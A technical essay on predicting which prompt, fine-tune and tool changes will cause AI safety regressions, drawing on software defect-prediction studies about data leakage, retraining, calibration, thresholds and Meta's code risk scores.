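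New software projects have too few commits to train a defect predictor, so *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2015) examined learning from other projects. More recently, Monteiro and colleagues compared CodeFlowLM, which fine-tunes a language model pre-trained on code, with BORB, an older method that retrains on accumulated batches. They used 19 Java projects with 19 to 335 defect-inducing commits each. Many of these projects are close in scale to an AI team's log.

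The scores are G-means, averaged over the 19 projects. The G-mean is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of harmful commits the predictor flags and the share of clean commits it does not flag. Flagging half of all commits at random would give 0.5.

| Method | Own project only | With other projects |
|---|---|---|
| BORB, best version for each project | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CodeFlowLM, using CodeT5+ | 0.54 | 0.68 |

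Predictors trained only on a project's own commits, with realistic label delays, were barely better than guessing. Data from other projects helped CodeFlowLM in 18 of the 19 projects. According to Monteiro and colleagues, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) had found a similar benefit with simpler features in 9 commercial and 10 open-source systems.

This is the strongest argument for AI teams to pool their logs, but pooling may be harder for them than for Java projects, which share a language and a broadly similar idea of a bug. One AI team may count an unwanted refund as a regression, while another may count a rude answer. Pooling is probably easiest within a company that runs several agents on the same base model. However, a new model would affect all those agents at the same time, so borrowed data from before the release would be out of date too.

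**A fresh start at each release.** A full reset discards everything the team has learned, and the table shows that the team would have nothing to replace it with for three months. A reset makes sense only if the old patterns are misleading. CodeFlowLM shows how this can happen on a small scale. In the Commons Collections project, only one of the first 300 examples was defect-inducing, and CodeFlowLM did worse than BORB. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that early clean labels may have a lasting influence on a model that never restarts, even after some of them are corrected. BORB can remove that influence because it rebuilds its predictor from scratch each time. A team can also retrain from scratch on the corrected log without discarding the log.

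The team can also keep the old ranking and adjust only the overall level of risk. If the base rate doubles from 2% to 4% after a release but the same kinds of changes remain risky, the team can add 0.71 to every log-odds score. A forecast of 12% then becomes 22%. Estimating this one adjustment takes far fewer new labels than training a new predictor, but it won't correct the ranking if the order of the risks has changed.

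An AI team can also apply old edits to the new model and test them again, which would make little sense for ordinary software. This gives current labels without a 90-day wait. Retesting the 69 known regressions, with 6,100 runs each with and without the edit, would take about 840,000 runs and show which regressions remain. The team would also have to retest a sample of harmless edits, because some may have become harmful. This works for prompts and tools, but a fine-tune of the old model would have to be trained again on the new one. No published study appears to have used this method to train a predictor.

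### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining seems to help small projects most. Hesamolhokama and colleagues normally refitted KG-Commit's learned parts after every 200 commits. Refitting after every 25 would have raised macro-F1 by 0.168 in Zeppelin, 0.089 in Zookeeper and 0.057 in Spark, the three smallest projects, while most of the others hardly changed. The best threshold for flagging a commit also changed over time, ending between 0.25 in Hive and 0.75 in Flink. A team that never revisits its threshold may flag far too many or far too few changes, even if the model still ranks them well.

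Retraining can also make a predictor worse. If a faulty grader marks harmless answers as harmful for a week, the labels will look like sudden drift, and a predictor retrained on them will learn the grader's errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. It retrains only when it has detected drift, collected enough labels and measured a loss of accuracy. Otherwise it alerts a person. It also tries each new model on part of the data before relying on it, and returns to the old one if the results are worse.

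The extra caution didn't always help. On 13 streams of general data, policies that retrained frequently did best when the penalty for retraining was low. When that penalty was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. A small logistic regression takes seconds to retrain, so an AI team can retrain it every week. Labels need more care, because correcting a wrong one may take many runs. The team should keep the previous predictor and check any sudden jump in the number of regressions by hand before training on it.

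## Testing the predictor without inflating its accuracy

Teams usually test a predictor on past changes whose outcomes they already know. The score will be too high if the predictor used information that wouldn't exist at the time of a real prediction, a problem called leakage. Testing on an unrepresentative set of changes or reporting the best of many attempts can also inflate the score. Most measurements of this inflation come from software, but the causes are statistical and apply equally to prompts, fine-tunes and tools.

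### Training on later changes

The simplest way to test the predictor is to divide past changes at random, train it on most of them and test it on the rest. The predictor may then learn from April's changes before it scores one from March. In software, a developer who spends a week on a faulty feature may submit five commits that introduce defects. If three of them are in the training data, the predictor can recognise the other two by their author, files and wording.

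Hesamolhokama and colleagues measured how the split affected three of the methods they compared with KG-Commit. The table shows the average AUROC across their 11 projects.

| Method | Random split | Trained on earlier commits, tested on later ones | Retrained as commits arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
| LApredict | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

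With a random split, gradient boosting scored 0.810, as high as KG-Commit's 0.809 in the realistic test. Comparing these figures would wrongly suggest that a standard method does just as well. The split had an even larger effect on gradient boosting's macro-F1, which was 0.720 with a random split, 0.583 with a split by date and 0.636 with regular retraining. The AUROC of LApredict changed little, probably because LApredict uses only the number of added lines and so has little to memorise.

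Splitting by date removes this leak, but the predictor stays fixed throughout the test, so the result may underestimate the accuracy of a predictor that the team would retrain in practice. Retraining as commits arrive, with a delay until their labels are available, comes closest to real use. The three tests also cover different commits, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in their results.

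Even with a split by date, a predictor built on a language model can look more accurate than it is. If a team asks a 2026 model to rate the prompt update that made Grok praise Hitler in July 2025, the model's training data may include news reports about the incident. The team should test such a predictor on changes made after the model's training data ends, or on private changes that nobody has written about.

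### Features and labels that didn't exist yet

Some features depend on information that doesn't exist yet when a developer submits a change. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine numerical features of VCCFinder, an older method for finding commits that introduce vulnerabilities. One counts later changes to the commit's files, and another counts the authors who make those changes. A harmful commit usually enters the dataset because somebody later fixed it, so its files nearly always have at least one later change. The study doesn't measure how much these two features raise VCCFinder's score.

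An AI team could easily make the same mistake by using as a feature the number of later edits to a prompt, or a risk category filled in after an incident. The team should save each record when the developer submits the change and compute the features only from that copy.

Labels can leak in the same way. *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and Papadakis, 2019) examines tests that assume perfect labelling, which lets the predictor train on vulnerabilities nobody had discovered at the time. In the invented team's last 90 days of changes, about ten are harmful, and the team has discovered six. A test conducted a year later would train the predictor on all ten unless the team removed the four it discovered late.

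Splitting by date doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues ordered their commits by date but labelled them using vulnerability fixes known by September 2024, so some training labels probably came from fixes made after the test period began.

The team should record the date it learned each label. For every simulated prediction, the predictor should train only on labels the team knew by the simulated date. The team should still score the predictions against the best labels available now, because under the older labels a correct warning would count as a false alarm if nobody had yet found the harm.

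### Duplicate code and the fall in vulnerability scores

A predictor can also do well by recognising examples it has already seen. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed formatting differences from four popular datasets and found that the training data contained exact copies of 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEFixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul's creators had tried to remove duplicates but missed copies that differed only in spacing.

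Related examples can leak information from the training set to the test set even if they aren't identical. Developers often fix the same vulnerability in several functions with one commit, and random splits put some of those functions in each set.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, by removing duplicates and keeping functions from the same commit in the same split. They trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%. The table shows how StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, performed on BigVul and on PrimeVul. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column shows the share of vulnerable functions the model missed with its threshold set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions.

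| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerable functions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68% | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3% | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18% | 90% |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly while its F1 fell sharply. Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a predictor that called every function safe would be 97.3% accurate, which is higher than StarCoder2's accuracy.

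Leakage accounts for only part of the fall, because PrimeVul also has better labels. In manual checks, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul were actually vulnerable, compared with 86% and 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) estimates that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets are wrong. PrimeVul also has a lower share of vulnerable functions, which reduces F1 even if the model is equally good at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The measure in the last column doesn't depend on that share, and it still rises from 69% to 90%.

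Ding and colleagues also paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, using only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 classified both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labeled both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than guessing. An AI team could build similar pairs from a harmful prompt edit and its repair, which would show whether the predictor detects what made the edit harmful.

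These results are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models can do. *SecCodePRM* (2026) evaluates newer models on PrimeVul and on SVEN, a smaller dataset with labels checked by hand. When models saw only part of the code from SVEN, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had only moderate recall. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained specifically for code security, had the best F1 and accuracy of the systems tested. Scores on SVEN aren't comparable with StarCoder2's on PrimeVul, so they don't show how much models have improved.

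### Two hundred prompts with ten revisions each

Suppose the invented team's 2,000 changes are ten revisions to each of 200 prompts. Every revision of four of the prompts causes misbehaviour, and the team labels those 40 revisions harmful. It then trains a predictor that memorises prompts. The predictor flags a revision if most of that prompt's revisions in the training data were labelled harmful, and it never flags a revision of a prompt that isn't in that data.

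The team tests the predictor on three splits of the data. For the random split, it divides the changes into five groups and tests on each group after training on the other four. For the split by date, it trains on the first eight revisions of every prompt and tests on the last two. For the split by prompt, it divides the prompts into five groups, keeping all ten revisions of a prompt in the same group.

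| Test | Harmful revisions found, original labels | Harmful revisions found, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 40 of 40 | 0 of 4 |
| Split by date | 8 of 8 | None to find |
| Split by prompt | 0 of 40 | 0 of 4 |

With the original labels, the predictor has an AUROC of 1 under the random split, because the training data almost certainly includes other revisions of every prompt. Splitting by date doesn't expose the problem, since the training data still includes earlier revisions of the same four prompts. When the team holds out whole prompts, the predictor gives every change the same score and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

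The labels are also wrong. They record that the system misbehaved after a change, but a safety regression requires more misbehaviour than in the previous version. If the first revision of each of the four prompts introduced the problem and the next nine did not change it, only four of the 40 positive labels are right, and the base rate is 0.2% instead of 2%. With corrected labels, the memorising predictor fails even under a random split. It flags nothing because no prompt has more than one harmful revision.

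The team should still hold out whole prompts after correcting its labels. Some prompts, such as those that control refunds, may really be riskier to edit, and a predictor can reasonably use this when somebody edits the same prompt again. But this won't help with a new agent. The team should therefore report one score for new revisions of prompts in the training data and another for prompts that aren't in it.

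### Labels that persist between releases

Researchers who predict which files are faulty have had a similar problem. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) examines pairs of releases from six Java projects. The usual test trains a predictor on one release and tests it on the next, but most files are in both releases and keep the same label. In Lucene, a search library, only 6.7% of the files in the newer release had changed labels.

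The researchers compared trained predictors with a rule that copies each file's old label and calls every new file clean. The rule doesn't use the code at all, yet its macro-F1 equalled or beat that of a random forest in all six projects. In Lucene, the rule scored 0.73 and the random forest 0.72. The random forest had a higher AUROC in every project, so it did learn something that copying misses, but AUROC puts a rule that gives only yes-or-no answers at a disadvantage.

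The random forest's score came mostly from files with stable labels. Among the Lucene files that developers had edited, its macro-F1 was 0.90 when the label stayed the same and 0.24 when it changed. The researchers also gave several language models the edit and the file's old label. Each of the six models with detailed results found at most one of the 25 files that had become defective.

A system in which several language models debate each edit found 13 of these 25 files (52%). It also wrongly flagged 29% of the roughly 860 edited files that had stayed clean, so only about one in 20 of its warnings about previously clean files was correct.

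Just-in-time prediction avoids much of this problem because each commit gets its own label. An AI team would reintroduce the problem by labeling versions instead of changes. The team can check for this by comparing its predictor with a rule that copies the label of the prompt's previous revision, and by reporting separate results for revisions whose label differs from the previous one.

### Testing on a balanced sample

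When harmful changes are rare, researchers sometimes remove most of the harmless ones from the test. Suppose the invented team tests the predictor that flags 200 changes on its 40 regressions and only 40 harmless changes. It would catch 24 regressions and raise about four false alarms, so its precision would be 87%. On the full year of changes, the same predictor has a precision of 12%. The general formula is

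precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F],

where π is the base rate, R is the recall and F is the share of harmless changes that the predictor flags. A team that can test only a balanced sample can use this formula to estimate precision at its real base rate, provided that the harmless changes in the sample are typical.

The changes used to test a predictor often aren't typical. Nguyen and colleagues note that most earlier work on vulnerable commits used only commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities. More than 90% of commits in FFmpeg, a video-processing project, and in the Linux kernel do neither. Nguyen's team tested eight methods with and without these ordinary commits. The table gives the AUROC of five of the methods on Linux.

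| Method | Without ordinary commits | Ordinary commits added to the test | Ordinary commits added to training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCom, a decision tree plus a neural network | 0.913 | 0.669 | 0.779 |
| TLEL, layers of random forests | 0.881 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| DeepJIT | 0.873 | 0.661 | 0.497 |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| LApredict | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.591 |

The balanced test misleadingly favored DeepJIT over logistic regression. After training on all the commits, DeepJIT classified nearly every commit as safe and did no better than guessing. Rebalancing the training data is legitimate, but Nguyen and colleagues tried five common ways of handling the imbalance, and these didn't improve the predictors and sometimes made them worse.

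In the study, the methods' average PR-AUC on Linux fell 98%, from 0.805 on the balanced test to 0.016 on the full one. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and random guessing scores about the base rate, which here is the share of commits that are harmful. By the paper's counts, that share was about 35% in the balanced test and 0.6% in the full one, so guessing would score about 0.35 and 0.006. The average method was therefore two to three times better than guessing in both tests, and most of the 98% fall comes from the lower base rate. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell, so the ranking got worse as well.

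An AI team would have the same problem if it tested a predictor only on famous incidents and their repairs. Telling the update that broke Grok from the one that fixed it is a different task from finding the harmful update among 50 ordinary ones.

### Choosing settings after seeing the outcomes

Developers usually try several features, methods and thresholds. If they choose among them by looking at the test results, the best score will be partly luck. Suppose the invented team tests on its latest 400 changes, eight of which are regressions. A predictor that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

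√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)],

where m is the number of harmful changes and n the number of harmless ones. With m = 8 and n = 392, this is about 0.10. If the team tries 20 such predictors, the best will score about 0.69 on average, even though all of them are useless. With a full year of 40 regressions, the best of 20 would still score about 0.59.

*From Illusion to Insight* tried 12 ways of turning code into numbers for its random forest and kept the one with the highest macro-F1 on the test set, where scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. This selection favoured the random forest, so its failure to beat the copying rule is stronger evidence than it first appears.

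The researchers tuned their debate system on one project, Lucene, trying 52 ways of assigning language models to the roles and seven limits on how much code the models could see. They then reported that the system found 52% of Lucene's newly defective files, but it averaged 41% in ten repeat runs of what appears to be the same configuration. With one round of debate, it found 50% in Groovy, 40% in JRuby, 32% in Derby and 29% in HBase, none of which the researchers had used for tuning. Some of the difference may be due to chance or differences between projects, but the reported score is highest on the project used to choose the settings.

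A similar doubt applies to Data2Behavior, which seems to have chosen its injection strength after seeing how the fine-tuned models behaved. The usual safeguard is to choose settings on a third group of changes, called a validation set, and to use the test set only once. KG-Commit does the equivalent for data that arrive over time by resetting its threshold every 150 commits, using only past commits whose labels are available.

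### What to hold out in an AI system

The right split depends on how the team plans to use the predictor.

| What to hold out | What to keep together | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | Changes released at the same time | How the predictor will do next month on the current system |
| Prompt families | Revisions, copies and translations of a prompt | How it will do on a new agent |
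| Base models | All changes to systems that use the same base model | How it will do after a switch of model |
| Training datasets | All versions of the same collection | How it will do on new fine-tuning data |

To find prompt families, a team can adapt a formula that *From Illusion to Insight* uses to match renamed files:

S(x, y) = 2 × (number of lines that x and y share) / (lines in x + lines in y).

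Two prompts of 30 lines each that share 24 lines have a similarity of 48/60, or 0.8. The team could group prompts whose similarity is above some threshold into the same family, and read a few pairs near the threshold to check it. The formula will miss translations and paraphrases, so a person or a language model has to look for those. Related datasets also need to be grouped. If one version of a collection contains 10% faulty examples and another contains 25%, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would make the task too easy.

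Another leak occurs when the same test runs supply both a feature and the label. Suppose the team runs a changed system 200 times before release and uses the number of failures as a feature, then runs it another 200 times and bases the label on all 400 runs. Even if no change affects the failure rate, the first count will have a correlation of about 0.7 with the total, because the total includes it. The team should use separate runs for the label, preferably on different conversations. If the conversations are the same, a few unusual ones can affect both the feature and the label.

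Strict splits use up data quickly. If the invented team's 40 regressions come from only 12 prompt families, a test on one-fifth of the families may contain two regressions or 15. The team can rotate the families so that each is in the test set once, and report how much the score varies. It probably can't hold out new prompts, a new base model and a later period at once, so it should start by testing the situation it will meet most often.

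### Two AI studies with strong safeguards

In their Alignment Forecasting benchmark, Chen and colleagues held out both the base models and the datasets used for testing, so the forecaster can't succeed by memorizing either. They also chose the threshold for yes-or-no forecasts on validation data and compared their method with seven simple baselines. One baseline predicts a regression when most other models fine-tuned on the same dataset had one.

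Some leaks remain. Training and testing use the same failure modes, and one of the four signals is how often each failure emerged in the training cases, so the result doesn't show how well the system would forecast a new kind of failure. The forecasters also get ten sample questions for each failure mode, which could help them predict the result of this particular test rather than the model's behaviour in general.

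A subtler problem is that the researchers measure the signal b, the model's rate of bad answers before fine-tuning, on the same 200 questions that determine the label. If they use the same answers for both, a starting rate that is high by chance makes a later rise look smaller, which could contribute to b's negative weight. The effect is probably small, because 4,000 answers are enough to estimate a rate of 3% to within about half a percentage point. A cleaner design would use 100 questions for the signal and the other 100 for the label.

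In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues guarded against tuning on the outcomes. They registered three hypotheses and the scoring rule in advance, and froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, so they could not quietly switch to a measure on which the forecasts did better. However, they revised the forecasts after the release, so readers have to trust that nobody had seen the outcomes before the revision. Publishing time-stamped final forecasts before the release would remove that doubt.

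Frozen forecasts don't correct grading errors. The same graders produced the forecasts and the observed rates, so a grader that misses half of all lies about tools would halve both numbers. The forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice the observed rate. People would have to read a sample of replies to detect this. The data also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts might be less accurate for those uses.

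The simulation did best on misbehaviours whose real rate changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. A team deciding whether to trust a forecast should therefore look at the results for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

A team can record its predictor's forecasts before the outcomes are known by running it silently for a few months. The system scores every change on submission and stores the score without showing it to developers. If developers saw the scores, they might repair a flagged change before release, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. In three months, the team would see about ten regressions, and it would then have to wait for late labels. With so few regressions, a measured AUROC of 0.76 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9.

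### A checklist for a reported accuracy

Before relying on a published or internal score, a team can ask:

1. Does each label mean that the change increased misbehaviour, or only that the system misbehaved afterwards?
2. Did every feature and training label exist on the date of the prediction?
3. Could revisions, copies or relatives of the test examples be in the training data?
4. Did separate runs or questions supply the features and the labels?
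5. Does the test have the real base rate and the ordinary harmless changes?
6. Did the developers fix the method and threshold before seeing the test outcomes, and how many versions did they try?
7. How many regressions does the test contain, and how wide is the margin of error?
8. Does the predictor beat simple baselines on the same test?

For the invented team, the last item would involve five baselines.

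| Baseline | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Call every change harmless | Accuracy, which is already 98% |
| Give every change the base rate of 2% | Brier score, which is already 0.0196 |
| Rank changes by the number of words changed | AUROC, and regressions caught for the same number of flags |
| Copy the label of the prompt's previous revision | Precision and recall |
| Use each failure mode's past frequency | AUROC and Brier score, if the predictor forecasts several kinds of failure |

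## Deciding what to do with a risk score

Even with a properly tested predictor, a team has to decide how to respond when a change gets a high score. It could test the change more thoroughly, release it more slowly, ask a second person to review it, or block it. Each response wastes time or work if the change is harmless, as most flagged changes will be. Software companies have tried several of these responses, but none appears to have published results for prompts, fine-tunes or agent tools, so the evidence on how scores work in practice comes from code changes.

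### Four hundred flagged changes

Suppose the invented team lowers its threshold, so that the predictor flags 400 of the year's 2,000 changes instead of 200. The predictor now catches 28 of the 40 regressions instead of 24, and its precision is 28 out of 400, or 7%. The other 12 regressions are among the 1,600 unflagged changes, a rate of 0.75%. A flagged change is therefore about nine times as likely to cause a regression as an unflagged one, but 372 of the 400 flags are false alarms.

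This is good enough for deciding where to test. If a full comparison takes 6,100 runs of each version, as in the labelling example, testing the 400 flagged changes takes 4.9 million runs, compared with 24.4 million for all 2,000. The tests would find about 22 of the 28 regressions among the flagged changes and raise about 19 false alarms. More than half of the alarms would be real, compared with a quarter if the team tested everything, because harmful changes are more common among the flagged ones. But the team would miss about 18 regressions across all 2,000 changes, instead of 8.

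The team could also assign a second reviewer, since only one or two changes per working day would need one. It could roll those changes out more slowly too, as Anthropic has promised to do for some changes to its models' instructions. A slow rollout mainly limits how many users a bad change affects, and may not reveal the harm. If the online shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a week and 5% of them use the new version, the team sees 500 conversations from that version in a week. A rise in misbehaviour from 1.0% to 1.5% would mean seven or eight bad conversations instead of five, which could easily be chance.

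Automatic blocking is much harder to justify, because the team would stop 13 harmless changes for every harmful one. Skipping tests for unflagged changes would also be a mistake, although a low score can justify a smaller test. The risk per unflagged change is only 0.75%, but these changes include 30% of the year's regressions, or one a month.

### Setting the threshold

A team can work out its threshold from costs. An extra test is worthwhile if

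p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the change is harmful, d is the share of harmful changes that the test detects, L is the loss if a harmful change reaches users, and c is the cost of the test. The threshold for p is therefore c/(dL). If a test costs $200 and detects 80% of regressions, and a typical regression costs $20,000, the threshold is 200/(0.8 × 20,000), or 1.25%.

In the hypothetical year, the 200 changes with the highest scores have a 12% risk of causing a regression, the next 200 have a 2% risk, and the rest have a 0.75% risk. The team should test the first 400. If a regression cost $10,000, the threshold for testing would be 2.5%, and the team should test only the first 200.

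This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, and common training methods can distort them. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained risk models at Meta on a sample with five harmless changes for every harmful one, because only about 0.2% of changes were harmful. If the invented team trained its predictor on such a sample, a change with a true risk of 0.5% would get a score of about 4.7%, and the team would test it unnecessarily.

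A team can often correct the scores afterwards. In Platt scaling, it fits a second, very small model on changes it has kept out of training:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(αq + β)),

where q is the predictor's raw score, and α and β are chosen so that the new probabilities p′ fit the outcomes as well as possible. Shahini and colleagues tried this on the three commit predictors whose calibration they had measured. It cut the average error of DeepJIT, the worst of them, from about a third to 2%, and that of CodeBERT4JIT, which uses a pre-trained language model, to 2–4%. LApredict hardly changed, because it is already a logistic regression. A second method, temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number, didn't help DeepJIT.

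After Platt scaling, the two neural networks rarely gave a commit a probability above 50%, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. A calibrated predictor should behave this way when only 8% or 13% of commits are defective, so the problem is the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if missing a defect is no worse than raising a false alarm. LApredict had the same problem without any scaling. It found only 2.4% of the defective commits from Qt, despite its low average error.

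The average error can also be low even when the scores in part of the range are far off, so the team should check the scores near its threshold. This takes a lot of data, because among 200 changes that each have a 2% risk, the team should expect four regressions but could easily see one or eight by chance.

A team that doesn't trust its probabilities can set the threshold by capacity instead, for example by testing the riskiest 20% of changes. This requires only a good ranking. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes how Meta does it. Engineers score three to six months of past changes and set the threshold at the score that the chosen share exceeded. A team can't tell from the ranking alone whether 20% is too many changes to test or too few.

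### Risk per unit of effort

Some changes take longer to check than others, so a team may want to rank them by risk per unit of effort. Kamei and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it found 35% of defect-inducing changes with 20% of the inspection effort. In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that simple rankings without any training, which sorted changes by a single feature from lowest to highest, could do better. For example, they found more defect-inducing changes for the same effort by starting with changes to the smallest files than by using the trained model.

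Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 lines. If they read two changes of 500 lines, each with a 50% chance of containing a defect, they can expect to find one defect. If they instead read 100 changes of 10 lines, each with a 4% chance, they can expect to find four. But they should also expect to open 96 harmless changes, and the line count doesn't include the effort of switching between changes.

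Huang, Xia and Lo (2017) found that the untrained ranking required developers to inspect many more changes, and that many of the top-ranked changes were false alarms. They proposed using a trained classifier to pick out the risky changes, then sorting only those by size. Fu and Menzies (2017) repeated the comparison project by project and found that the untrained rankings did not consistently beat trained models. Sorting by a single feature worked better when they used labelled data to choose the feature.

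The number of lines changed is a poor measure of testing effort for AI systems, because testing a one-word prompt edit can take as many runs as testing a complete rewrite. If every change takes the same effort to test, ranking by risk per unit of effort gives the same order as ranking by risk, and small changes no longer rank higher for being small. The two rankings can differ when a team compares kinds of change that cost different amounts to test. Suppose it costs $200 to test a prompt edit and $2,000 to test a fine-tune, because the team has to repeat the training with several seeds. With $10,000, the team could test 50 prompt edits with a 4% risk each or five fine-tunes with a 10% risk each. On average, the prompt edits would contain two regressions and the fine-tunes would contain 0.5.

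### Warnings at Google and Ubisoft

*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis et al., 2013) describes a trial at Google in which the code review tool marked files that seemed prone to bugs. The researchers found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. One likely reason is that the warnings didn't include what to do about a risky file.

Nayrolles and Hamou-Lhadj (2018) developed CLEVER at the games company Ubisoft to flag risky commits and suggest fixes based on similar past faults. On 12 Ubisoft systems, 79% of the commits it flagged were risky, and it found 65% of all risky commits. These figures measure the accuracy of the predictions but don't show whether developers who received the warnings released fewer bugs.

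### Meta's risk scores for code

Meta has published the most about using risk scores. It traditionally blocked most code changes at busy times such as holidays to avoid outages. The risk score let it hold back only the riskiest changes. Abreu and colleagues tested this on about 181,000 past changes, 305 of which had caused a severe fault that affected users. Meta's experts had traced each fault to its cause, so the labels are probably better than those from SZZ.

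| Share of changes held back | Harmful changes caught by logistic regression | Harmful changes caught by the best language model | Share of the language model's flags that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, used at weekends | 57 of 305 | 80 of 305 | 0.9% |
| 10%, used when a fault would affect users moderately | 85 of 305 | 129 of 305 | 0.7% |
| 50%, used when a fault would affect users severely | 258 of 305 | 270 of 305 | 0.3% |

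More than 99% of the changes held back would have been harmless. Meta could accept this because the alternative was to hold back nearly every change, and because the block was temporary. Authors could rework the change, wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager for an exception. A team that normally releases every change would find the same precision much harder to accept.

The model also identified risky changes better than experts did. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta's experts had listed sensitive parts of the code, and that these parts accounted for 27% of all changes and 38% of the changes that caused outages. A model that scored individual changes would have caught 61% of the outage-causing changes while holding back the same total number of changes.

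Besides testing on past data, Mockus and colleagues describe what happened when the system was in use. In the winter of 2023, it flagged 16% of changes, and developers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, developers released 42% more changes and outages fell by 52%, so outages per released change fell by about two-thirds. The researchers credit the risk model, but there was no control group, and the previous winter also had a freeze. In the test on past data, holding back 27% of changes would have caught only 61% of the harmful ones, so holding back 16% probably can't explain the whole improvement.

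Meta (2025) makes broader claims with less support. It reports that during a major event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of outages. It also mentions early models for predicting the risk of configuration changes. These models would be the closest equivalent to a predictor for agent tools, but the paper gives no results for them.

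The best evidence that warnings affect behaviour comes from a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). Over five weeks, the researchers randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups. One group had the usual review, and the other had an extra reviewer with relevant experience and a warning that developers could bypass by giving a reason. In the second group, developers abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the time from submission to release was only 0.45% longer.

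Unlike Google's warning, Meta's included the name of a person to ask and highlighted the lines that looked risky, which may be why developers responded to it. But the trial didn't measure outages, so it's unclear whether the extra comments caught real faults, and some of the abandoned changes were probably harmless.

Meta also uses low scores to let changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its score is in the lowest 5%. For automated sources with a good record, the limit is the lowest 50%. In addition to having a low score, most changes must pass fixed rules, a review by a language model and automated checks.

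Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. These are measured outcomes, but RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents with human review too. To find out whether skipping human review did any harm, Meta would have to send a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers. Some of the paper's other figures need care. For example, it reports that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%, but a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

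Amazon's Prime Video has not yet tried its predictor in practice. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports 92.6% precision and 78.8% recall on past changes. It also reports that about 5% of commits cause incidents. If about 5% of the changes in the test were risky too, the predictor wrongly flagged only about one harmless change in 300, which would be far better than Meta's results. If half of them were risky, the same test results would mean a precision of only about 40% in practice. The planned trial, in which the predictor will score live changes without affecting them, should show how precise it is in practice.

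### How acting on a score spoils the labels

Once a team acts on its risk scores, the scores affect the labels it will use to train the next predictor. A blocked change never reaches users, so nobody learns whether it would have harmed them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

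If the invented team blocked all 400 flagged changes, its log of released changes would contain 12 regressions in 1,600. A predictor trained on this log would have no examples of the riskiest changes and might give them low scores. Labelling every blocked change harmful would also be inaccurate, because 93% of them were harmless. Unlike a bank, an AI team can still run the blocked version on test conversations and label it from the results.

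Uneven testing also distorts the labels. Suppose the team gives flagged changes a full test, which finds 22 of the 28 regressions among them, and gives the others a quick check, which finds 3 of 12. The predictor flagged 22 of the 25 regressions in the log, so its recall appears to be 88%, but it actually flagged 28 of 40, or 70%. If the team retrains on this log, whatever features led to the extra testing will look more dangerous than they are, and similar changes will get even more testing.

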